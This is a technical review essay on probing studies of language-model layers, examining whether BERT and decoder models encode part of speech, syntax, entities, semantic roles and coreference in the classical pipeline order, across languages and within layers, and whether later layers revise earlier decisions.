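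The older evidence on decoders goes against the pipeline. In GPT, Liu and colleagues found that coreference peaked below syntactic dependencies.

Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which examined models ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, seemed at one point to give the opposite answer. A version circulated in October 2025 as *Echoes of BERT: Do Modern Language Models Rediscover the Classical NLP Pipeline?* covered eight pipeline tasks, used the expected layer and the center of gravity, and answered yes. It reported that part of speech and dependencies came in early layers, entities and semantic roles in middle layers, and coreference and relations in later ones, both in BERT and in the decoders Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

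This is the most direct test of the order in decoders, and its result differs from the one for GPT. The measures could explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues' result is based on where single-layer scores peak, and a task can peak in a late layer even if most of its improvement came in earlier ones. The eight-task version used the same two summaries as the 2019 paper, so it has the same weaknesses, including a tendency to place tasks that are spread evenly across the layers near the middle.

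The reported order is also coarser than the traditional one. It groups entities with semantic roles, so it doesn't show which of them comes first. It places both above dependencies, which agrees with the 2019 abstract but not with the expected layers for BERT-large, where entities came below dependencies.

Another reason to give the pipeline result less weight is that Li and Subramani make no claim about the pipeline in the abstract of the version published in 2026. They describe a study of 25 models that focuses on two properties of single words.

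### Word forms in 25 models

The two properties are a word's dictionary form, or lemma, and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. For "walked", a classifier must predict "walk" in one task and past tense in the other. Li and Subramani trained classifiers on every layer of models with 12 to 48 layers and up to 8 billion parameters, so even the largest is small by current standards. They used a linear classifier, a small neural network with 64 hidden units and, for inflection, a random forest (a collection of decision trees).

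In English, the linear classifier identified lemmas with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers and less accurately in higher layers. The decline was steepest in the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large, from about 90% to 30%, while the decoder Pythia-6.9B remained fairly accurate. The small neural network lost less accuracy in the higher layers, so these layers must still contain some information about the lemma in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

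Accuracy on inflection stayed between 90% and 100% at every layer, and the neural network did no better than the linear classifier. The researchers also gave each word a random label, the same one wherever it occurred, to see how well a classifier could do by memorizing words. The inflection classifiers did much better on the real labels than on the random ones, but the lemma classifiers did not, so lemma accuracy is weaker evidence of how the models organize vocabulary.

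These results show that encoders and decoders of very different sizes can share a layer profile for two properties that depend mostly on the word itself. An ending such as "-ed" usually reveals the inflection without any context, so context can add ten points at most. The pipeline's order depends instead on how models use context. Li and Subramani take the contrast between the two curves as an extension of the hierarchical view of language models, but neither property is one of the five pipeline steps, and a flat curve does not place a property at any particular level of a hierarchy.

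### Studies that look for the best layer

Much recent work on layers is about finding the most useful one. Skean, Arefin and colleagues found in *Layer by Layer* (2025) that intermediate layers of language models often give better features for other tasks than the final layer. This fits Fayyaz and colleagues' curves, which rise to a peak and then fall. It doesn't show whether tasks peak in the pipeline's order, because they could all peak at the same intermediate layer.

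Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, identify a central phase in which the vectors vary along more independent directions than elsewhere. They report that this phase contains the first full linguistic abstraction of the input and that models in which it starts earlier tend to predict text better. The finding would count against a pipeline if syntax, roles and coreference all became readable together in this phase, but it would be compatible with one if they became readable one after another, either within the phase or in the layers before it. Deciding between these cases would require a curve for each task across the layers, in addition to the location of the phase.

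Larger decoders may have more than one peak. The forum post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* reports experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which have 80 layers each. The models' representation of relations between two items, and of analogies between four, peaked in layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The post suggests that the double peak may be related to how the models process information across longer texts.

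Relations and analogies of this kind are not pipeline tasks, but a pipeline task with a two-peaked curve would be a problem for the measures from 2019. The center of gravity could fall between the peaks, and the expected layer would not reflect the second peak if it added no new information. An analysis of pipeline tasks in models this deep would therefore need to report the whole curve.

Some studies compare encoders and decoders on other kinds of information. For example, *Where meaning lives* (2026) tests five models of each type, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on psycholinguistic features of words rather than parsing or coreference. Among the comparisons of newer models, only the October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper addresses the pipeline's order.

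### Several places inside one layer

All of these comparisons treat each layer as a single unit, but a layer computes several sets of vectors before it produces its output. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear classifiers on eight of them. In the decoders they tested, a layer first normalizes its input, rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. It then applies attention and adds the result to the input. Finally, it normalizes that sum, passes it through the three steps of the feed-forward network, and adds the result to the sum from before normalization to produce its output.

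In their language experiments, Odonnat and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text-classification tasks. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text before classifying it. Classification worked best about 70% of the way up the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families, or 60% on average.

The second normalization was the best location in eight of the nine models, and the layer's output was never the best. The table shows the accuracy in percent, averaged over the nine models.

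| Vectors given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of the final layer | 58.5 |
| Output of the layer at 60% depth | 59.0 |
| Second normalization of the layer at 60% depth | 60.9 |

Moving from the final layer to the layer at 60% depth improved accuracy by half a point, and reading a different set of vectors within that layer added another two points. In the smallest Llama model, the choice of vectors determined whether the layer at 60% depth beat the final layer. The output at 60% depth scored 1.1 points below the final output, while the normalized vectors there scored 2 points above it.

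The normalized vectors are unlikely to contain more information, because the model computes them by rescaling vectors it already has. They also have the same number of dimensions as the layer's output, so the classifier doesn't gain from a larger input. A more likely explanation is that the normalized vectors are easier to use after averaging. If one token's vector is ten times as long as another's, it dominates the average, and normalization removes most of that difference.

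The advantage may therefore be smaller in BERT, which normalizes its vectors after each addition, so every layer's output is already normalized. An edge probe also reads particular words rather than averaging a whole text. In vision models, Odonnat and colleagues instead got the best results from an intermediate step of the feed-forward network, most often in the final layer.

The 60% figure describes a good place to read text features in general. It comes from accuracy averaged over all 24 tasks, none of which compares pipeline steps, so it neither supports nor contradicts the order. Differences within a layer matter more for future tests of that order in decoders. If dependencies were easiest to read after the second normalization and coreference from the layer's output, the choice of vectors could change where one task appears relative to the other. Researchers could check this by calculating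 each task's expected layer separately for each set of vectors and comparing the resulting orders.

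## Whether the order holds in other languages

English shows who did what to whom mostly through word order, while Russian and Finnish rely more on word endings. A model of Russian can therefore get from the words themselves some syntactic information that a model of English has to get from context. This could change which layers syntax becomes readable at, and perhaps the order of the tasks.

A study needs at least two pipeline tasks to test the order. Suppose the expected layers for dependencies and coreference are 3 and 6 in an English model, 5 and 8 in a Russian model, and 5 and 4 in a Finnish model. Only the Finnish model reverses the order, but a study of dependencies alone would find them two layers higher than in English in both models. Most multilingual studies test only one kind of task, so they can show that a property moves to a higher or lower layer but not whether the order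 holds.

### Four pipeline tasks in Dutch

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim tested four pipeline tasks on Dutch text, leaving out constituents and semantic roles. They compared BERTje, a BERT model trained only on Dutch, with multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages. Both models have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The tasks differ in some details from the 2019 English tasks.

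| Task | Training examples | Labels | Details that affect the comparison with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 75,165 from Wikipedia, 185,999 from news | 16 | the English data has 48 tags |
| Dependencies | 69,293 from Wikipedia, 173,619 from news | 34 | the probe receives the dependent word's whole phrase |
| Entities | 114,288 | 5 | one label is for spans that are not entities |
| Coreference | 139,005 | 2 | the mentions can be in different sentences |

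For every task, De Vries and colleagues examined the mixing weights, the cumulative scores and the accuracy of separate probes on each layer. They report that the mixing weights peak between layers 5 and 9 for all the tasks together, but don't give a peak layer for each task. The largest weights for part of speech alone span the same range. They warn against comparing these peaks directly with the 2019 centers of gravity.

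De Vries et al. (2020) conclude that BERTje, a Dutch BERT model, encodes the tasks in an order similar to the English one. They give the English order as part of speech, entities, dependencies and coreference. This matches the expected layers for BERT-large, but the abstract of "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (2019) puts parsing before entities.

The part-of-speech and dependency weights were mostly the same for Wikipedia and news, so they don't depend on one set of texts. The positions of the entity and coreference tasks are less certain. Context improves entity accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Coreference accuracy never exceeds 72.9%, and guessing gives 50%. Coreference mentions can also be far apart, which could move the task to a higher layer even without a pipeline.

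BERTje's probes put more weight on layer 0 than multilingual BERT's do for every task except coreference. De Vries and colleagues attribute this to multilingual BERT's shared vocabulary, in which one word piece can belong to several languages. For example, "die" means "that" in Dutch and "the" in German, and is a verb in English, so its layer 0 vector in multilingual BERT carries less information about its use in Dutch.

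The weights also peak at a lower layer in multilingual BERT than in BERTje on every task. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that multilingual BERT has to start turning its vectors back into particular word pieces earlier because it has so many pieces and languages to choose from. The difference hardly matters for tagging after fine-tuning. On the BERTje project page, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and colleagues report 96.48% accuracy for BERTje and 96.20% for multilingual BERT on the Wikipedia treebank.

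### Different depths within part-of-speech tagging

De Vries and colleagues then looked more closely at part of speech, using one probe for each of the 13 sets of vectors in each model. All 26 probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the test tokens. The analysis covers the other 1,720 tokens, which at least one probe mistagged.

On these tokens, different tags follow different curves:

- For closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, scores rise over the first six layers and then mostly stay level.
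- Nouns and proper nouns become readable quickly and remain fairly stable, especially in multilingual BERT.
- Verbs keep improving for more layers than nouns.
- Adjectives and adverbs become harder to identify in later layers.

The kinds of error also change across the layers. In the lower half of both models, the probes more often mistake verbs for determiners and proper nouns for pronouns. In the upper half, they more often confuse nouns with adjectives. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the meaning of these words matters more for BERT's final predictions than their part of speech.

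The probes tag some words correctly at the bottom and top of the model but not in between. In a phrase meaning "the free but responsible man", they tagged "maar" ("but") as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 of BERTje and at layers 3 to 7 of multilingual BERT. Each layer has its own probe, so the isolated error at layer 10 could be an accident of training, but the five consecutive errors in multilingual BERT are less likely to be.

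This variation is a problem for the idea that each task has its own region. A conventional tagger finishes all its tags before passing them to the parser, which needs the verb to find its subject and object. In these models, verbs keep getting easier to identify across the layers after nouns have leveled off. A single layer number for part of speech therefore depends on the mix of verbs, nouns and adjectives in the test text.

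The 1,720 difficult tokens are a smaller problem for an order based on averages, because a ten-point change in accuracy on them changes accuracy on the whole test set by only 1.5 points. Part of speech could still come before coreference on average, even if some verbs become readable at later layers than some coreference links.

### Word forms in 42 languages

The broadest multilingual evidence covers only morphology. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) introduces 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task tests one feature (case, gender, number or tense) of one part of speech in one language. For the tense of English verbs, for example, the probe might have to decide whether "read" in "I read your letter yesterday" is past or present. Every task has 2,000 training examples, and no target word appears in both the training and test data, so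 a probe can't succeed by memorizing words.

The researchers tested multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar 12-layer model trained on more text. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over all 247 tasks.

| Vectors given to the probe | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Layer 1 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| Mix of all layers | 90.4 | 91.8 |

Single-layer accuracy then rises gradually and, in the upper layers, almost matches that of the mix. Acs and colleagues conclude that these models encode morphology much higher up than the 2019 results suggested. The high accuracy in the upper layers is weak support for this, because information that an early layer makes readable can persist in later ones. The slow start is better evidence, since layer 1 accounts for less than a fifth of the total gain in multilingual BERT and none of it in XLM-RoBERTa.

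Part of the delay could come from how the models split words. Multilingual BERT splits the target words into 3.1 pieces on average, and the probe nearly always used the last piece. The lower layers may first have to combine information from the word's other pieces.

The layer results are also averages over an uneven set of languages. Of the 247 tasks, 212 are in Indo-European languages, including 79 in Slavic languages, while only two are in English. The study doesn't give separate curves for each language, or for parsing and coreference, so it can't show whether the pipeline order holds in any one language.

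### Word order in English, Russian and Korean

*Cross-linguistic comparison of linguistic feature encoding in BERT models* (Otmakhova, Verspoor and Lau, 2022) gives separate results for English BERT, a Russian model and a Korean model, each with 12 layers. In the main test, a linear classifier used the vector of the opening marker to judge whether two neighboring words had swapped places. The English and Russian sentences came from news articles and were translations of each other. A second experiment used translated talks and swapped only verbs with neighboring nouns. The table gives the accuracy in percent at selected layers, including the best layer in each column.

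| Layer | English, news | Russian, news | Russian, talks | Korean, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 | 90.3 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 90.3 | 94.4 | 98.3 | 89.5 |
| 11 | 87.3 | 94.8 | 97.9 | 88.8 |
| 12 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 87.5 |

On news, accuracy peaks at layer 5 for English and layer 11 for Russian. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute this to the Russian model needing more layers to encode a more complex grammar, but that model already scores 93.7% at layer 5, only 1.1 points below its best. The clearer difference is that English accuracy falls after layer 5, while Russian stays high until layer 11.

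The best layer also varies within a single language. In the Russian model, it drops from 11 to 6 when the test uses the talks and the more limited swaps. For English, Jawahar and colleagues found that the same kind of test peaked at layer 9, four layers higher than here. The six-layer gap between English and Russian is therefore not much larger than the differences a new dataset can produce.

In Korean, accuracy depended more on which units the researchers swapped than on the layer. When they swapped stems and grammatical particles instead of whole words, accuracy was at least 98.5% at every layer.

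Otmakhova and colleagues also hid a word that had to agree in number with a distant one, and checked at each layer whether the model's word predictor preferred the right form. English BERT's accuracy rose from 68% at layer 1 to 98% at layer 10. The Russian model reached only 62% at layer 11, then jumped to 99% at layer 12. They again point to Russian morphology, but this test has the same weakness as Aoyama and Schneider's, and a separately trained probe might find grammatical number in lower layers.

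Word order and agreement are both syntactic, so these experiments don't compare pipeline steps. Otmakhova and colleagues use the 2019 order to explain their results, so those results can't also be independent evidence for it.

### Multilingual decoders

Li and Subramani's study of word forms includes five languages besides English. Linear classifiers identified inflection with more than 90% accuracy in most layers for Chinese, German, French and Russian, and with 80% to 90% accuracy for Turkish. Accuracy in identifying a word's dictionary form fell in Turkish from about 95% in the lowest layers to 25% in the highest, while in Russian and Chinese it remained at 60% to 80%. Li and Subramani found that rare words caused most of the errors, and Turkish has many rare forms because it builds words from long chains of endings.

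*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) tests a higher level of language, the relations between parts of a text. Accuracy rose quickly and leveled off around layers 10 to 15. In Turkish and Thai, it dropped by almost half in higher layers. Each of these two studies covers one level of language with its own models and probes, so comparing their curves would not show the order of tasks across layers.

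Other recent work on layers concerns the languages themselves. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses probes to identify the language of a sentence. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines which language a model relies on internally. It finds that probes of the model's vectors disagree with estimates from its word predictions, and that shifts generally come later in the predictions.

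Decoders see only the preceding words, which could also create differences between languages. Acs and colleagues masked positions around a word in different combinations to estimate how much each position helps a probe. On average, the next word supplied about 10% of the total contribution. When the probe predicted the grammatical case of Hindi nouns, the next word supplied 68%, because Hindi puts the word that governs case after the noun. A probe on a decoder's vector for the noun might therefore find little information about case, even if the model uses case correctly one word later.

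### Separating language from everything else

Models trained on different languages usually differ in other ways too. The Russian model that Otmakhova and colleagues used started from the weights of multilingual BERT, while their English model started from random weights. Both had 12 layers, but the Russian model had 180 million parameters and the English one 110 million. Kunz and Kuhlmann's seven monolingual models also differed in their training data. Any of these differences could shift the layer where a task appears by one or more.

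The test data also differ between languages. In *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages* (2020), case has four possible values in German and six in Russian, so predicting case is a different classification problem in each language. Even within one language, the choice of annotation scheme can change the layers at which a task appears.

Words alone may make questions easier to classify in some languages than in others. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) reports that the best layer for classifying questions in a multilingual encoder is 2 for Arabic and 5 for English. But a classifier based on word counts reached 97.4% in Arabic, well above the best probe's 85.7%, and only 83.6% in English. The low layer for Arabic may therefore reflect how its questions are worded rather than how the encoder processes Arabic.

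Several studies hold some of these factors constant. In *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders*, Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues used ELMo models trained by the same method for seven languages. They tested nine properties of whole sentences, from length to whether the meaning had been altered, and found no clear difference between ELMo's two contextual layers. The Goldfish models in Li and Subramani's study are the most closely matched. Each of the six languages has its own model, with 12 layers, 124 million parameters and about 200 million tokens of training text.

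| Study | Same across languages | Different across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Otmakhova and colleagues, word order | content of the test sentences, number of layers | starting weights, training text, vocabulary |
| Acs and colleagues | model, number of examples per task | amount of training text, pieces per word, available features |
| Li and Subramani, Goldfish models | model size, amount of training text | vocabulary, size and content of the treebanks |
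| Ravishankar and colleagues | training method, type of task | accuracy of the automatic parses, amount of probing data |

Using one probe for all languages would remove differences in the probes' training data. But when *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applied probes trained in one language to another, fewer succeeded in all five models tested. Such a failure could mean the model represents the second language differently, even if the information becomes readable at the same layer.

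A better design would match the models and the data from the start:

1. Train a separate model for each language on translations of the same texts, with the same architecture, vocabulary size and training procedure. Matching the number of word pieces would not be enough, because multilingual BERT needs 1.7 pieces per word in English and 2.6 in Belarusian.
2. Repeat the training with several random seeds in each language.
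3. Label translated test sentences for all the pipeline tasks under one annotation scheme, and give every probe the same number of training examples.
4. Calculate each task's expected layer at matched context lengths, then compare the tasks within each language.

For coreference and dependencies, the last step gives

d = expected layer of coreference − expected layer of dependencies.

The pipeline order predicts that d, the later task's layer minus the earlier task's, is positive in every language. If a language's grammar or vocabulary moves both tasks up by two layers, d stays the same. To separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary, researchers could also train two models on the same language but split words differently in each.

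The random seeds matter because d would vary even between models of the same language. Suppose its standard deviation between training runs is 0.7 layers. With one model per language, the difference in d between two languages would have a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about one layer, from chance alone. Averaging ten models per language would reduce this to 0.7 × √(2/10), or about 0.3 layers.

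Running the pipeline tasks on the Goldfish models would take little compute and could serve as a first test. These models are decoders, so the results would not transfer directly to BERT. With one model per language, only large differences in d would be worth following up.

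## Whether later layers revise earlier decisions

Tenney and colleagues (2019) also report that the pipeline order holds on average, but that in individual sentences BERT "can and often does" depart from it, using higher-level information to revise a low-level decision. A conventional pipeline can't do this, because once its tagger has marked "today" as a common noun, the later components have to work with that tag, even if they find evidence against it.

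BERT has no path from a higher layer back to a lower one, so "revising" a decision can only mean that a higher layer's vectors support a different label than a lower layer's do.

### Four traces

The evidence comes from a few sentences in OntoNotes, which has labels for all the pipeline tasks except dependencies. Tenney and colleagues ran the sentences through BERT-base and recorded how each probe's predictions changed as it gained access to more layers.

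In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "toronto" refers to a sports team that lost. According to Tenney and colleagues' poster, the probes settle on Arg1, the role of the one beaten, by layers 2 to 3. They first classify "toronto" as a place, then switch to organization over layers 3 to 7.

The other main example is "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical", where "china today" is a broadcaster. The part of speech of "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type from date to organization in layers 4 to 5. The probes at first label the role of "today" as an expression of time. Arg0, the role of the one who did the blacking out, becomes a candidate only in layers 6 to 9.

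The appendix adds "petro basque" and another "today", this time the television program. The table sorts all four cases by direction.

| Words | What changes first | What changes afterwards | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "toronto" | role: Arg1 by layers 2–3 | entity type: place to organization, layers 3–7 | higher to lower |
| "today" (program) | entity type: date to creative work, by layer 4 | phrase type and part of speech | higher to lower |
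| "china today" | part of speech, layers 3–5; entity type, layers 4–5 | role: Arg0 considered from layers 6–9 | lower to higher |
| "petro basque" | part of speech: proper noun at layer 2 | phrase type, layers 3–4 | lower to higher |

Only the first two cases fit the claim. In the other two, the labels change in pipeline order, with the part of speech corrected first and the higher-level labels after it. A pipeline whose tagger needed several layers to reach its final tag would produce the same pattern.

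The television program example is the stronger of the two inversions, because conventional systems tag words before they look for names. The Toronto example is weaker because it reverses the order of entities and semantic roles, and the position of entities in the pipeline was already partly a matter of convention.

### The choice of sentences

Tenney and colleagues looked for ambiguous sentences because most labels are easy to predict and their traces would be uninteresting. For each labeled span or pair of spans, they averaged the probes' highest label probability over the layers. They kept sentences in which this average was 0.7 or less for more than one label, and picked examples to show from among them.

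This filter selects for prolonged uncertainty more than for revision. Suppose the 13 probes for a word give their top label a probability of 0.95 when they are confident and 0.5 when they are not. If the label flips with only one undecided probe in between, the average is (12 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 13 = 0.92, and the filter excludes the word. At least eight of the 13 probes would have to be undecided for the word to pass. The filter therefore misses quick revisions and includes words whose label never settles, so the share of revisions among the selected sentences is weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary text.

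The paper doesn't report how often later layers revise earlier decisions. In an earlier abstract on Google's research site, Tenney and colleagues wrote that BERT "occasionally inverts the order", while the final abstract uses "often". To measure the frequency, researchers could take every word in the dataset that has labels for two tasks and count how often the higher-level label settles first and the lower-level one then changes.

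### What a changed label means

A different probe makes the prediction at each depth, so a label can change because the probes differ. Researchers could measure this by training several probes at the same depth with different random seeds. If two such probes disagreed on 3% of words, and probes one layer apart disagreed on 4%, most of the apparent changes between those layers would be noise. A shift over several layers, like Toronto's, is less likely to be noise, but the paper does not report a comparison of probes trained at the same depth.

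The first label may also not be BERT's decision. BERT has no entity types, and a probe given only the word "toronto" will predict whatever type the word usually has in the probe's training data. Suppose the odds in that data are 9 to 1 that Toronto is a city, and each layer then adds evidence that favors the team by 3 to 1.

| Layers of context | Odds, city to team | Probability of the team |
|---|---|---|
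| 0 | 9 : 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 : 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 : 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 : 27 | 75% |

The top label changes at the third layer, but every layer shifts the prediction in the same direction, so no layer reverses an earlier one. We would expect a trace like Toronto's if context gradually outweighed a default label.

Some of the defaults may come from how the text was prepared. The examples appear in lower case. If BERT received them that way, it had no capital letters to show that "China Today" is a name, and a version of BERT that keeps capitals might have tagged "today" as a proper noun much earlier.

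The claim also requires the first change to cause the second, and their order alone cannot establish that. The words "playoffs" and "hits" are evidence that Toronto is a sports team, whatever its semantic role. The role label alone is not enough to identify a team, because Toronto is also Arg1 in "he visited Toronto", where it is a city. If the role helps, it must be through the combination of Arg1 with this sense of "smoked", and the trace does not show when BERT determines the verb's sense.

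### What an intervention would have to show

An experiment on the Toronto sentence would have to change only the information about the role in the layer 3 vectors, without affecting any information about "playoffs". If the role causes the revision, the later probes should then keep predicting the place label. The invented results below would support the claim.

| Change to the vector for "toronto" | Probability of organization at layer 7 |
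|---|---|
| none | 0.80 |
| role information removed at layer 3 | 0.35 |
| an equally large but unrelated change at layer 3 | 0.78 |
| role information removed at layer 7, after the revision | 0.79 |

The third row controls for the possibility that any damage to the vector would have the same effect, and the fourth tests the timing. Even the result in the second row would mean little if removing the role also removed the verb's sense, so the experimenters would have to check that probes could still read that sense from the altered vectors. They would also need to test many sentences.

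A revision can come too late to affect how the network processes other words. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) proposes that when a language model answers a question about an entity, the question's tokens take up information about the entity in a critical window of layers. If the model refines the entity's vector after that window, the answer doesn't benefit. Similarly, BERT might change the entity type of "toronto" at layer 7 in a way that a probe can detect but that never affects any other word's vector. A full test would therefore also measure what BERT predicts for a masked word elsewhere in the sentence.

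### Typical and untypical subjects

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) later used many sentences instead of a few to measure when context overrides what a word suggests by itself in BERT-base. They trained a probe on each layer to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind, and then split the test nouns by whether the word alone suggests the right answer. Both nouns in "The chef chopped the onion" suggest the right answer, because chefs usually chop and onions don't.

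For typical nouns, probe accuracy was high from layer 0 onward. For untypical ones, predictions from the early layers followed the word's meaning, and the probes became accurate only after the middle of the network. Most nouns in ordinary text are typical, so average accuracy across all nouns is high at every layer and hides the low early accuracy on untypical ones.

The split exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a noun as untypical when a probe misclassified its context-free vector, so accuracy on these nouns starts at zero by definition and can only go up. Their second test avoids this problem by swapping subjects and objects to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", which contain the same words as the originals. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy, so BERT must have used word order.

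When the researchers trained and tested the probes on sentences in which words had moved by up to two places, accuracy on untypical nouns was close to chance. This means that a noun's approximate position in the sentence was not enough information for BERT.

These results make it more plausible that readable labels often change between layers, at least for words in unusual roles. But word order overrides the default here, and word order is not a higher-level decision in the pipeline's sense. The study also gives a reason to doubt the Toronto example. The probes labeled "Toronto" as Arg1 by layers 2 to 3, which is early for an analysis based on word order. A place name is more likely to be Arg1 than Arg0, so the supposed higher-level decision may have come from the word alone.

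*Derivational Probing* offers less direct evidence about revision. It conjectures, from a few failures, that BERT-base makes agreement errors because it links subject and verb too early. If so, the later layers did not repair the mistake, which would be evidence that they do not easily revise earlier decisions.

### Early guesses in decoders

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) measured how often next-word guesses change between the first layer and the last in four decoders: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The inputs were beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs, cut off at random points, so nobody selected the text for ambiguity.

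Predictions were read from middle layers with TunedLens, which applies a learned linear map to a layer's vector and passes the result to the model's own word predictor. The map is trained so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, although those tokens make up only about a third of the final predictions. The last layer overturned about 80% of these guesses. It also overturned nearly all first-layer guesses that were outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

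The first layer already makes some use of the context. Its guesses match the final prediction about 20% of the time, whereas a token drawn at random from the ten would match about 3% of the time, since the ten together account for about 34% of final predictions.

To test whether the lens itself favors frequent tokens, Gupta and colleagues trained a version that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early guesses, so they conclude that the early vectors really contain little else. Their conclusion is convincing, but it also makes "guess" a less fitting word. A lens trained to match the final prediction will produce common tokens whenever the vector contains little information about that prediction, just as an entity probe defaults to the city for "toronto". The 80% therefore shows how much context is missing at layer 1, not how many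 decisions the model later reverses.

The layer at which a predicted word first reaches the top rank also varies with its part of speech. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" reach it around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reach it closer to layer 20. This result concerns words the model is about to produce, so it doesn't show when a model identifies the part of speech of a word in its input.

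Gupta and colleagues did intervene on the models in another experiment. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one.

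The experiment shows that the model can still recover the right set of answers after a change in the early layers, but not after one in the late layers. This suggests a way to find the last layer at which BERT can still change its reading of a word. The test would insert the vector for "toronto" from a sentence about the city into a sentence about the team, at one layer at a time, and find the last layer at which the probes still identify the word as the team. It would not show which information BERT uses to correct the reading.

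### Revision as more words arrive

All the changes so far happen between layers while the text stays the same, because BERT has the whole sentence from the start. People, by contrast, often revise an analysis when the next word rules it out. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", most readers take "the grant" as the thing noticed until they reach "gained". Linguists call such a sentence a garden path.

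The two kinds of revision are easy to confuse because both appear as a sequence of changing labels. The vector for "noticed" can vary with the layer and with how much of the sentence BERT is given. The 2019 traces show changes across layers for the full sentence. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) ran BERT from scratch each time they added a word and compared the vectors at the same layer.

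The researchers used 24 sentences like the one about the professor, 24 like "The dancer assigned the ballet achieved incredible success", and 281 noun compounds such as "the public service", where "public" looks like the main noun until "service" follows. Each was paired with an unambiguous version, made for example by adding "that" after "noticed". They compared vectors by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

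Every new word changes the vectors of the words before it, even in unambiguous sentences. In those sentences, the next word moved a vector in BERT's last layer by 0.34 to 0.39 on average. In the two kinds of longer sentence, the fourth word after a given word moved that word's vector by only 0.04 or 0.05 on average. In the ambiguous versions of those longer sentences, the first verb's vector moved by 0.14 or 0.15 when the second word of the disambiguating part arrived. That is an angle of about 32 degrees, compared with about 18 degrees for the fourth word in the unambiguous versions. In compounds, the second noun moved the first noun's vector by 0.41, compared with an average of 0.34 for the next word across all positions in their unambiguous partners.

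BERT changes its representation of a word more than usual when later words require a new reading. This difference was larger in the middle and upper layers than in the lower ones, and Madureira and colleagues relate it to the 2019 suggestion that upper layers can disambiguate lower-level decisions. The link is loose because each run starts again from layer 0 with one more word. A large change at layer 9 means that layer 9 responds to the new word, but the layers below it may have supported the correct reading from the start of that run.

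The study also examined two dependency parsers built on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, in which a revision appears as a changed link in the parse. In the ambiguous sentences, large shifts in the parsers' internal distributions correlated strongly with changed links (0.79 to 0.99) and less strongly with changed labels (0.23 to 0.86). Both parsers mix the layers of their encoder, so these results don't show at what depth the revisions occur.

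Madureira and colleagues list several limits of their study. BERT learned from full passages and may treat a cut-off sentence as odd, the results varied a lot between sentences, and all the ambiguities were resolved within three or four words.

### Two readings at once

A decoder can't revise in this way, because its vector for a word never changes once computed. It could still keep both readings open. Hanna and Mueller (2024) tested this with interventions on garden-path sentences in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. A comma following "After the politician signed the bill" means that the bill is what the politician signed, while "was" means that "the bill" begins a new clause. The probabilities of these two continuations show which reading the model prefers.

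Sparse autoencoders split a layer's activity into thousands of features. Only a few of these are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. When applied to the small model Pythia-70m, they showed that most of the influential features in the lowest layers responded to single words, such as "the". Features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses appeared in the upper layers.

The researchers then switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the clause-end features to match. This reversed the model's preference. Doing the same to an equal number of random features had no effect, a kind of control that the Toronto case lacks.

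Features for both readings were active in the same ambiguous sentences, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. A separate probe for parse structure also gave both readings some probability. If BERT's lower layers similarly represent both the city and the team, the change from one label to the other would be a shift in weight between two existing readings rather than a revision of an earlier decision.

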